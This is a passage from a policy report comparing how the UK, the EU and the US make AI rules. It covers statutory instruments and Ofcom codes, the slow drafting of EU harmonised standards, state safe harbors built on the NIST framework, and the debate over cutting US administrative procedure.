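Courts can quash an instrument if the minister misread or exceeded the law, skipped a required procedure, or made an irrational decision. A judge set out these three main grounds in a 1984 case about trade unions at a government intelligence agency. Courts can also quash most instruments that breach human rights. Irrationality is hard to prove, because judges generally ask whether any reasonable minister could have made the decision. Claimants must also sue promptly, and within three months at most. But a research group worried about dangerous models would probably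 get into court more easily than in the United States or the EU, since British judges often hear campaign groups on matters of public importance.

British courts decide questions of law themselves, without anything like Chevron deference, and tend to read Henry VIII powers narrowly. In 2023 the Home Secretary used one of these powers to define "serious disruption" by protesters as anything "more than minor". Both Houses let the instrument through, although the Lords had rejected similar wording in a bill a few months earlier. The Court of Appeal held in May 2025 that the instrument was unlawful because "serious" can't mean "more than minor". Ministers would face a similar limit if an Act let them define "advanced AI models".

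Judicial review has already affected the use of AI. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased.

Courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. If an Act breaches human rights, a senior court can declare it incompatible with them, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. A government with a secure majority can therefore protect a contested AI rule from most court challenges by putting it in an Act.

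### Ofcom's codes

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search companies to reduce the risk that people use their services for crimes, and to protect children from harmful content. The Act states these duties broadly, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that recommend particular measures. A company counts as complying if it follows a code, but it may use other effective measures instead.

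Ofcom must consult before it writes a code. It then sends the draft to a minister, who lays it before Parliament. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later. The table combines dates from the government's *Online Safety Act* page and Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance* with those of the consultation and the children's codes.

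| Step | Date | Days since the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The Act receives royal assent and becomes law | October 26, 2023 | 0 |
| Ofcom opens its consultation on illegal content | November 9, 2023 | 14 |
| The consultation closes | February 23, 2024 | 120 |
| Ofcom publishes the first codes | December 16, 2024 | 417 |
| Duties on illegal content become enforceable | March 17, 2025 | 508 |
| Duties to protect children become enforceable | July 25, 2025 | 638 |

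The consultation requirements in the Act explain only part of the long wait, although *A guide to the OSA and its implementation* (2025) attributes the wait to them. The public had 106 days to respond, but Ofcom then took 297 days to study the responses and finish the codes, about three months longer than the US health department took at the same stage of its rule on predictive tools. The parliamentary stage took 91 days, and companies also needed that time for their first risk assessments.

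Ofcom has kept revising the codes. It closed another consultation on April 24, 2026 and announced its decisions on June 25. In November it proposed stronger measures against child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Companies that break their duties risk fines of up to 10% of global revenue.

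### The gap for AI chatbots

Ofcom can't use a code to extend the Online Safety Act to new kinds of service. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it doesn't generate pornography. Two chatbots could give a user the same illegal instructions, and the Act might cover only the one that searches several websites.

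Ministers decided to fill this gap with a Henry VIII power, which lets them amend the Online Safety Act by statutory instrument to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain crimes. Hanson and Levitt told peers about the proposal on March 2 (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026), and it became law 58 days later as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers must report on their progress by December 31, 2026 unless they have already laid draft regulations, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

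Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Tech Policy Press that the power amounted to introducing "a third of the Online Safety Act". The outlet's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* notes that Parliament would get only a yes-or-no vote on the resulting rules.

That limit matters for difficult details such as intent. Whether content is illegal can depend on what a person intended, but a chatbot has no intentions. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that one member of the Lords wanted ministers to promise that the new rules would not require proof of human intent for AI-generated content. If ministers leave this out of the regulations, peers won't be able to add it. They could only reject the whole instrument, which would leave the gap open.

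Ministers can reasonably answer that chatbots developed faster than Parliament could legislate. But so far the government hasn't used the power to make rules quickly. It published its proposals for consultation on December 8, 2026, 223 days after it obtained the power, and gave the public seven weeks to respond. After the consultation, it will have to write the regulations and get Parliament's approval, and Ofcom may need to revise its codes.

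### The data protection code

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which limits the decisions that companies and public bodies can make about people by computer alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on June 19, 2025, loosened those limits and let ministers order the Commissioner to write codes on particular subjects.

The looser rules took effect on February 5, 2026, "with minimal notice", according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Ministers did not sign the regulations ordering a code on AI and automated decisions until April 16. They laid the regulations before Parliament on April 21, and the regulations came into force 21 days later, on May 12 (Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*), almost 11 months after the Act passed.

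The code will give guidance on handling personal data when developing and using AI, with specific advice on children's data. The Commissioner had started work before the order, but Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* described the timing as unclear in February. No draft appears to have followed by early December 2026. Once there is a draft, the law requires the Commissioner to consult on it, and the code must then spend 40 days before Parliament.

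Meanwhile, companies have been able to use the looser rules for ten months without the code. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* reports that the Commissioner published separate draft guidance on automated decisions and took comments until May 29. That guidance is quicker to issue because it doesn't go before Parliament. The statutory code will carry more weight because courts must take it into account where relevant, although breaching it won't automatically mean breaking the law.

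### The 2023 principles

In March 2023 the Conservative government avoided all these steps by publishing five principles for AI and asking existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. They had no legal force, so the government could publish them without a bill, statutory instrument or vote, and take comments on them at the same time.

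The approach also let regulators begin with the sectors they knew. But at least 13 regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, and the principles neither required them to act nor gave them new powers. The medicines regulator could control a diagnostic tool, for example, but no regulator had a general power to inspect a large model before its release. The government considered legally requiring regulators to take account of the principles but never did.

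Regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that they needed money and closer cooperation as well as more legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

The government relies on voluntary cooperation for the most powerful models too. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests models before release, but it can't demand access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister said the government had worked closely with AI companies and the US government for several weeks "to retain access" for the institute (Narayan, 2026). The institute kept its access and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October 12, but a regulator with a legal right to test the model would not have needed to negotiate.

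### The promised AI bill

Labour promised binding rules soon after winning the 2024 election. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, said in July 2024 that ministers would seek "appropriate legislation" on developers of the most powerful models, BusinessCloud reported. The government never introduced a bill. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that even the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the next year, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include a bill.

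Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn. On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator, bans on some uses and prior approval for certain high-risk systems (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It found that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones. More than 70 members of both Houses also asked the government to support a ban on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. The government declined, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

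The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. A lawyer interviewed in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, since developers can license their training material, and those that don't will usually face a civil lawsuit. Copyright law also doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

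On November 18 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It found, among other things, that the government had no power to require access to models, make developers report incidents or stop a release. In its reply to the human rights committee two days later, the government again emphasized the role of existing regulators.

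On November 30, Burnham instead made international agreement on AI the priority. Speaking to the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, he said humans must keep control of AI and proposed four principles, on control, transparency, independent checks and beneficial use. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, during Britain's presidency. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

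Starting with other countries makes some sense, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A strict British law might lead them to withhold models from Britain without making those models safer. But international agreements create no duties in British law until Parliament legislates, so a G20 agreement alone would not bind developers in Britain. If ministers introduced a bill after the summit, Parliament took a year to pass it, and a regulator then needed as long as Ofcom took over its first codes, developers' duties would begin around April 2030. Britain must hold a general election before then, by August 2029. Burnham accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit.

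Ministers may have a faster route in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. If Parliament passes the clause, the cybersecurity law could give Britain some of its first binding powers over leading AI developers. Burnham acknowledged that the bill would not address all the wider problems of AI.

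## Can technical standards take the place of AI rules?

Governments that lack the time or expertise to write detailed AI rules can leave some of the details to technical standards. A standard is a specification that experts have agreed on, such as a method for measuring how often a program makes mistakes. Private organizations write most standards, and compliance is normally voluntary. But a standard can have strong legal effects if a law or a court attaches consequences to following it.

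### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

In the EU, the main consequence of following a harmonised standard is a presumption of conformity. For example, the AI Act requires software that screens job applicants to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number or test. Standards bodies can fill that gap with a harmonised standard, which they write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that software following it meets the requirements it covers. A regulator can rebut the presumption but has to find the evidence to do so. If a company uses its own method instead, the company has to show that the method is good enough.

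A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2025) that the standards "are not mandatory" but would make compliance much easier. They matter more to developers of some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, who can generally assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards but otherwise need an outside body to do it.

American agencies more often use incorporation by reference, in which a binding rule requires companies to follow a named standard. A 1995 law directs agencies to use private standards where practical. For example, the Commerce Department's rule on training runs could require developers to count operations using a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). But federal regulations let an agency incorporate only a specific edition. If ISO improved the method a year later, the department would normally need another rulemaking to adopt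 the change.

Old standards can therefore stay in force for decades. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used a temporary power to adopt existing standards without taking comments. Many of its limits on workers' exposure to chemicals date from then, partly because an appeals court in 1992 struck down an attempt to update hundreds of them. The FDA has more flexibility because it can recognize a new edition of a standard by publishing a notice. Device makers that declare they follow that edition can usually submit less test data.

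A standard can also matter in a lawsuit even when no statute mentions it. If an AI tool injures a patient, the developer can cite compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find that the standard was too weak. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm that their tugs could have avoided with working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

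### The AI Act's harmonised standards

The Commission starts the process by adopting a formal request as an implementing act. On May 22, 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, it sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are Europe's national standards organizations. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 30, 2025.

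In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) updated the request to match the final law and moved the deadline to August 31, 2025, only 69 days after the decision. The two bodies missed that deadline too.

A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. National organizations appoint most of its experts. European Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law but do not write the text. They also review drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that in February 2025 about a dozen officials had found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

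A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which people can comment and the national organizations vote. The organizations normally vote again on the revised text. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it. The table follows two standards through these steps.

| Step | Quality management (EN 18286) | Risk management (prEN 18228) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's first request | May 22, 2023 | May 22, 2023 |
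| First deadline | April 30, 2025 | April 30, 2025 |
| Draft goes to public enquiry | Late 2025 | May 7, 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | Adopted July 12, 2026 | Publication planned for March 30, 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 14, 2026 | Not yet |

EN 18286 explains how a company should organize and document its work on high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard supporting the Act, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records its adoption and citation. It appears to be the only AI Act standard that the Commission had cited by early December 2026. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents, but some of these, including technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, give no presumption of conformity.

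The risk management draft reached the enquiry stage almost 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Commission took three months to assess EN 18286. If it takes as long to assess this standard, and JTC 21 meets the March 2027 date, companies that make hiring software will have about five months to apply the standard before their duties begin in December 2027.

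### Causes of the delay

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. The Act also contains requirements that no international standard covered. The committee had started before lawmakers settled the text, so the requirements were changing as it worked.

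The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organizations should manage AI, for the Act's quality management duty, but decided it was unsuitable because it used a different concept of risk. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still sell software that treats applicants unfairly.

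In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If national organizations approved a draft at the enquiry stage, the two bodies would skip the second vote, publish the standard and address the comments in its next version.

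This shortcut resembles an American interim final rule, though the drafts still go to the ordinary working groups and to a public enquiry. Even if a consumer group finds a serious mistake during the enquiry, the mistake could remain in the published standard. The Commission would then have to notice the mistake and either refuse to cite the standard or cite it with restrictions.

### Common specifications

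The Commission can also write technical requirements itself. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt common specifications by implementing act if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

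The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, but the Commission told the Ombudsman it was not planning common specifications. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish and to fill any gaps with guidance. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission has begun drafting this guidance because several standards may not arrive until April 2027. Guidance does not need a vote by member states, but it gives companies no presumption of conformity.

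To write common specifications, the Commission would need much of the expertise that JTC 21 has spent years assembling. It might also want to reuse text that belongs to a standards body. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, describes the copyright question as unresolved.

The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 law that governs European standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists slow adaptation to software among the reasons. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new law, so it will probably come too late for the first AI standards.

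### Private standards as part of EU law

Private experts write harmonised standards, but the standards can have legal effects, so the EU courts have begun to treat them partly as public law. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder blamed a supplier's crushed rock for cracks in a Dublin youth center. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock. The Court of Justice said it could. It held that the standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference that gave it legal effect.

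The Court also held that the presumption of conformity, which helped the rock reach the market, did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the rock was good enough under the sales contract. Similarly, a company that buys hiring software could probably still sue over the software's quality even if it follows every harmonised standard.

Standards bodies raise money by selling their documents, so people may have to pay to read a standard that forms part of the law. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two nonprofit groups had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in consumer products. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests. The Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure because people need to be able to find out what the law requires. In the United States, the D.C. Circuit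 held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online for noncommercial use if agencies had incorporated them into law.

The European ruling did not abolish copyright in standards. In *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025), CEN-CENELEC calls free reading access an important issue but wants to preserve intellectual property. At a hearing in March 2026, a Commission official interpreted the Court's case law to mean that standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to highlights published by an EU advisory committee (EESC, 2026).

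The dispute over AI standards concerns an earlier stage, when the standards are still being drafted. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies lobbying, asked for JTC 21 working-group agendas and minutes and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission said it did not hold these documents. It later argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes. On that view, the public gains a right to read a standard only after it is too late to influence the text, although people can comment during the enquiry.

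In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She considered the lack of access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue because the standards can affect fundamental rights.

### The NIST framework and state safe harbors

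The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's harmonised standards. Its most influential AI framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance and does not regulate companies. Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it in January 2023. Under its four headings, a company assigns responsibility for risks (govern), identifies whom a system could harm (map), tests the system (measure) and decides what to do about the results (manage).

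In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework, with about 200 suggested actions. Neither document sets a score that a product must reach. Very different companies can therefore use them, but it is hard to judge whether a company has complied.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The center can develop tests and advise on standards, but it has no general power to require developers to provide models or follow standards.

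States have given NIST's work some of the legal effect that Congress did not.

| State law | Role of the framework or standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, data security (2018) | Helps a company defend itself in a lawsuit over a data breach if it reasonably follows a recognized security framework | In force |
| Colorado, AI discrimination (2024) | Would have helped a company defend itself if it found and fixed a violation and followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar one | Replaced in May 2026 before taking effect |
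| Texas, AI governance (2025) | Protects a company that finds its own violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California, advanced AI models (2025) | Requires large developers to publish how they use recognized standards; gives no general protection for following them | In force since January 1, 2026 |

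The Texas law forbids, among other things, developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and no court appears to have interpreted the defense. A judge would have to decide what it means to "substantially" follow a list of suggestions from which companies are supposed to choose. A company could reasonably argue that it needed to follow only the suggestions relevant to its product. The attorney general could respond that a company doesn't qualify for the defense by choosing the easiest ones.

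The Texas defense also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. This avoids the problem of outdated editions, but it lets a federal agency change the effect of a Texas law without a vote in Texas or a federal rulemaking. That could realistically happen, because the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework. Some state courts have rejected laws that automatically adopt future versions of outside standards, on the grounds that legislators can't hand over their power this way.

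### Are standards faster than rules?

The table compares how long several AI documents took to complete. The start dates are not perfectly comparable, because the health department's rule is timed from its finished proposal, which excludes the drafting.

| Document | Period measured | Days | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department rule on predictive tools | Proposal to final rule | 266 | Binding |
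| NIST generative AI profile | Executive order to publication | 270 | None by itself |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | First request for information to publication | 546 | None by itself |
| California rules on automated decisions | First request for comments to approval | 955 | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to publication | 1,178 | Binding |
| EN 18286 | Commission's request to citation | 1,241 | Presumption of conformity |

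The first harmonised standard took about two months longer than the AI Act itself. Part of that time overlapped with negotiations over the Act, but the standard still took another 824 days after the EU published the final law. NIST was much faster, even though it received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations on its main framework, partly because it was not writing requirements that would create a legal presumption.

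Companies can agree on a standard quickly when each benefits from using the same one. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it four months later. The protocol specifies how two programs exchange data, and companies that dislike it can use something else. JTC 21 has a harder job because its members are arguing over what will count as compliance with a law.

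These dates suggest that standards take much longer to produce when they will have legal force. More people then have a reason to object, and officials have to check the result. The emergency measures of October 2025 saved time mostly by shortening those steps.

### Expertise and influence

The strongest reason to use standards is that governments need help with technical detail. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests give repeatable results and which can be gamed. The Commission defends industry's large role in JTC 21 on these grounds and adds that companies are the main users of the standards.

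But companies also benefit if the tests are easy to pass. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias Baked In* (2025) found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. The counts may differ partly because a consultant could appear as "independent" in a survey. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without a public list of experts and their clients.

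A count of members is also a poor guide to how much work each one can do. Drafting takes years of meetings, which a large company can pay several employees to attend. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of €1.37 million a year for work on standards in every field, and gives the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), such groups can comment on drafts as observers in technical committees and can send experts to the working groups. They do not vote on whether to adopt a standard.

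Participation can still affect the text. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that a consumer group helped draft the quality management standard from the beginning, and an organization for small businesses leads the working group responsible for it. An outsider who only comments at the enquiry stage has less protection than under the APA, because nobody has to publish reasons that a court can review. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation. A job applicant has no such right, though a national court could ask the Court of Justice what the standard means.

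International standards can also save companies from testing the same product differently in each country. The AI Act has so far produced less of this benefit than it could have. JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC (2024), a newsletter from the trade unions' confederation. Colorado's original law would have accepted ISO/IEC 42001, while the Commission rejected it as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty. A company selling in both places might have needed two management systems for the same product, but the EU gets standards written for its own law.

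### Standards and judgments about rights

Experts have long written harmonised standards for physical dangers. They can measure how much nickel a watch strap releases and compare the result with a legal limit. A standard on discrimination is harder to write because people disagree about both what to measure and what the limit should be.

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job, and 60 of the younger applicants and 30 of the older ones meet the employer's requirements. A perfectly accurate program would pass exactly those applicants, so the older group's pass rate would be half the younger group's. A program that passed 45 people from each group would equalize the pass rates but reject at least 15 qualified younger applicants and pass at least 15 unqualified older ones.

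Engineers can define accuracy and equal pass rates precisely, but they have no special authority to choose between them. The choice depends on what equality requires and whether the employer's requirements are fair. JTC 21 could avoid making this choice by telling each company to select a measure and record its reasons. That would leave the decision to the company selling the software, and it would fit poorly with the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices.

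Lawmakers could instead decide which differences in treatment are acceptable and ask standards bodies only how to measure them. The same division would work for reports on large training runs. Engineers could write a standard for counting operations, including those from later training, while Congress or the Commerce Department set the threshold and made reporting compulsory. The standard would make the reporting rule more precise but would not by itself require any developer to report.

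## Would less procedure produce faster and better AI rules?

If Congress required reports on large training runs and let the Commerce Department set the threshold, the department would still have to publish a proposal, answer comments and prepare for a lawsuit. Cutting those steps would save some time, but it might not save much if something other than procedure is holding AI rules back. It could also do more harm than good if the steps catch serious mistakes.

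### Procedure and the other causes of delay

The shortage of binding AI rules has several possible causes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Exempt agencies finish similar rules much sooner | Mixed: Commerce can put an export rule into effect on the day of publication, but took 18 months to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule under the same exemption |
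| No statute | Governments with light procedure also fail to act | Strong for the most powerful models: British ministers can change a rule in weeks but have no Act to use |
| Change of government | Work stops after elections, whatever stage it has reached | Strong for the training-run proposal, which stalled after President Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Too few technical staff | Hiring specialists shortens drafting | Nobody appears to have measured this |
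| Lobbying | Texts stall or shrink after private contacts | Some: California narrowed its rules while companies lobbied |
| Disagreement about the risk | Legislatures stall as well as agencies | Hard to separate from lobbying, since either can stop a bill |

These causes also make one another worse, as *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) explains. Agencies tend to have too few staff, and the same managers oversee several projects, so even a small requirement can delay a rule until someone has time for it. Opponents use the delay to lobby, and an election may then bring in officials who don't want the rule. On this account, procedure helped keep the training-run proposal unfinished until the 2024 election ended it.

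It's hard to test whether less procedure speeds up rulemaking by comparing exempt rules with ordinary ones, because agencies tend to take shortcuts on rules that are urgent or easy. The health department offers a better test, because it took comments on its grant rules until March 2025 and then dropped that commitment. A researcher could measure how much faster those rules became, then subtract any speedup in the department's other rules. If the time fell from 300 days to 150 for grant rules and from 300 to 260 for the others, ending comments would explain about 110 of the 150 days saved. The researcher would have to count from the start of drafting and include rules that the department abandoned. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

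On present evidence, the main obstacle to licensing or compulsory testing of powerful models is the lack of a statute authorizing them, and reducing procedure would not change that. Procedure is a more plausible obstacle where an agency already has the power it needs, as Commerce probably did to require reports on training runs.

### The argument for cutting procedure

Lawyers usually defend administrative procedure by saying it gives agencies legitimacy and protects them from capture, in which private groups bend an agency to their own ends. Bagley, a law professor, thinks it does neither reliably and does a great deal of harm. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so agencies avoid or weaken actions likely to provoke a lawsuit.

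One of his examples concerns wetlands. Two agencies wrote a rule defining which waters the Clean Water Act covers, after the Supreme Court had twice rejected their reading of the law. They reviewed 1,200 scientific studies and responded to more than a million comments. Many commenters, including several states, asked for fixed distance limits in place of a vague standard of "reasonable proximity". The agencies adopted such limits, and some of those states then sued, arguing that the limits were not a logical outgrowth of the proposal. An appeals court suspended the rule nationwide. By 2019, conflicting court orders had left roughly half the states under the new rule and half under older ones.

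*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the EPA took three years to change one number in its air pollution standard for fine particles. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation, although the APA asks for a "concise" one. An AI threshold is also one number, and AI technology changes much faster than the science on fine particles. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls this kind of rigidity "catastrophic" in fields such as AI.

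Bagley also argues that procedure slows regulation more than deregulation. An agency that dislikes an existing rule can enforce it less, which courts rarely review, but an agency that wants a new rule must go through the whole process. Kovacs largely agrees in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, a response to Bagley's article.

The best reply is that procedure also makes rules last, as the slow repeal of the health department's AI duties showed. A developer will be more willing to pay for a permanent testing team if it expects the duty to survive the next election. The law professor Aaron Nielson has made a version of this argument. Bagley answers that it holds only under narrow conditions, when a rule offers companies several ways to comply and the agency prefers one that needs a large upfront investment. Most AI rules wouldn't meet those conditions, but some could, for example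 by letting developers either build their own testing laboratory or wait for outside testers before each release.

### The argument for keeping it

Comments can improve a rule, as vendors' objections to the General Services Administration's AI clause showed. They also bring evidence that agencies might otherwise miss. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments to ten federal agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate businesses did. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, so agencies were hearing about some findings early.

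A comment's citations are an imperfect measure of how useful its evidence is. An engineer who explains from experience how companies count training operations may help the agency most without citing anything. The study also covers only proposals and requests to which the government later responded. Agencies also often cite comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues report Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

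Bagley's strongest evidence against comments is that business dominates them. In a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, industry submitted 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%, a ratio of about 20 to 1. But the imbalance was larger before the agency published its proposals, when industry had 170 times as many meetings, letters and phone calls with it as public interest groups did. The ratio was smaller in court. Bagley counted rulemaking cases in two federal courts in Washington and found that regulated companies or their associations brought 66, while public interest groups took part in 30, or about 2 to 1.

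These figures come from different sets of rules, but they suggest that business has the largest advantage in private contacts, which would continue even if an agency stopped taking comments. Bagley responds that procedure helps create the imbalance, because the logical-outgrowth test pushes the real bargaining into the period before the proposal. He mentions two remedies that would keep comments: paying for public interest groups to take part and limiting how much material anyone can submit.

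The argument that procedure gives agencies legitimacy is weaker. The military is exempt from most of the APA, and Americans trust it more than most institutions. The IRS long ignored many of the usual procedures, and people still paid their taxes. Regulated companies care more about procedure than the general public does. In *The Administrative Procedure Act at 80*, Clifford (2026) recalls that one of the APA's main drafters called it "a bill of rights" for people agencies regulate, and argues that the law has protected them too little.

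Some reformers would therefore add procedure. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Who Opposes the (Revised) Regulatory Accountability Act?* (2026) describes one such proposal, a 2017 Senate bill. The bill would have set minimum comment periods of 30 days, or 60 for major rules, which most agencies already allow. It would also have made agencies disclose all the technical information they used, which would protect outside researchers if the Supreme Court ended the *Portland Cement* duty. Bagley objects more to other parts of the bill, such as oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules.

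Favoritism is the most serious worry for AI, because a few companies build the leading models and officials have friends and enemies among them. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a judge in California could compare the government's changing reasons with its record. Nobody could make that comparison under the APA for the export letter of June 2026. Bagley doubts that courts catch much favoritism, since a favored company can help an agency write respectable reasons, and many favors consist of doing nothing. He is probably right about quiet favors, but open retaliation against one company leaves better evidence.

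That argument supports requiring written reasons and court review more than requiring advance public comment. Congress could keep the first two requirements and let rules take effect sooner.

### Five reforms

*Happy 80th Birthday, APA* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) points out that much of the complexity of rulemaking comes from outside the APA. A president could therefore shorten White House review of AI rules without new legislation, but the reforms in the table would all need a statute.

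| Reform | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Express power to define and update terms | Most doubts about the agency's authority | Comments, White House review and court review of the agency's reasons |
| Exemption for model licensing | Comments, White House review and approval of forms | Court review, free-speech claims and the right to a fair hearing |
| Emergency rules that expire | Comments before the rule takes effect | Proof of an emergency, and the ordinary process for a permanent rule |
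| Fixed review dates | The agency's freedom to ignore an outdated rule | Comments and reasons for any change |
| Deadlines that courts enforce | The agency's freedom to put off a required rule | The work of writing it, and disputes over who can sue |

Giving an agency express power to update a rule makes the rule safer in court but doesn't by itself make rulemaking faster. Congress could add a shorter process for changing a threshold, such as a 15-day comment period limited to new test results. It would have to do so expressly, because a later statute can't otherwise override the APA's procedures.

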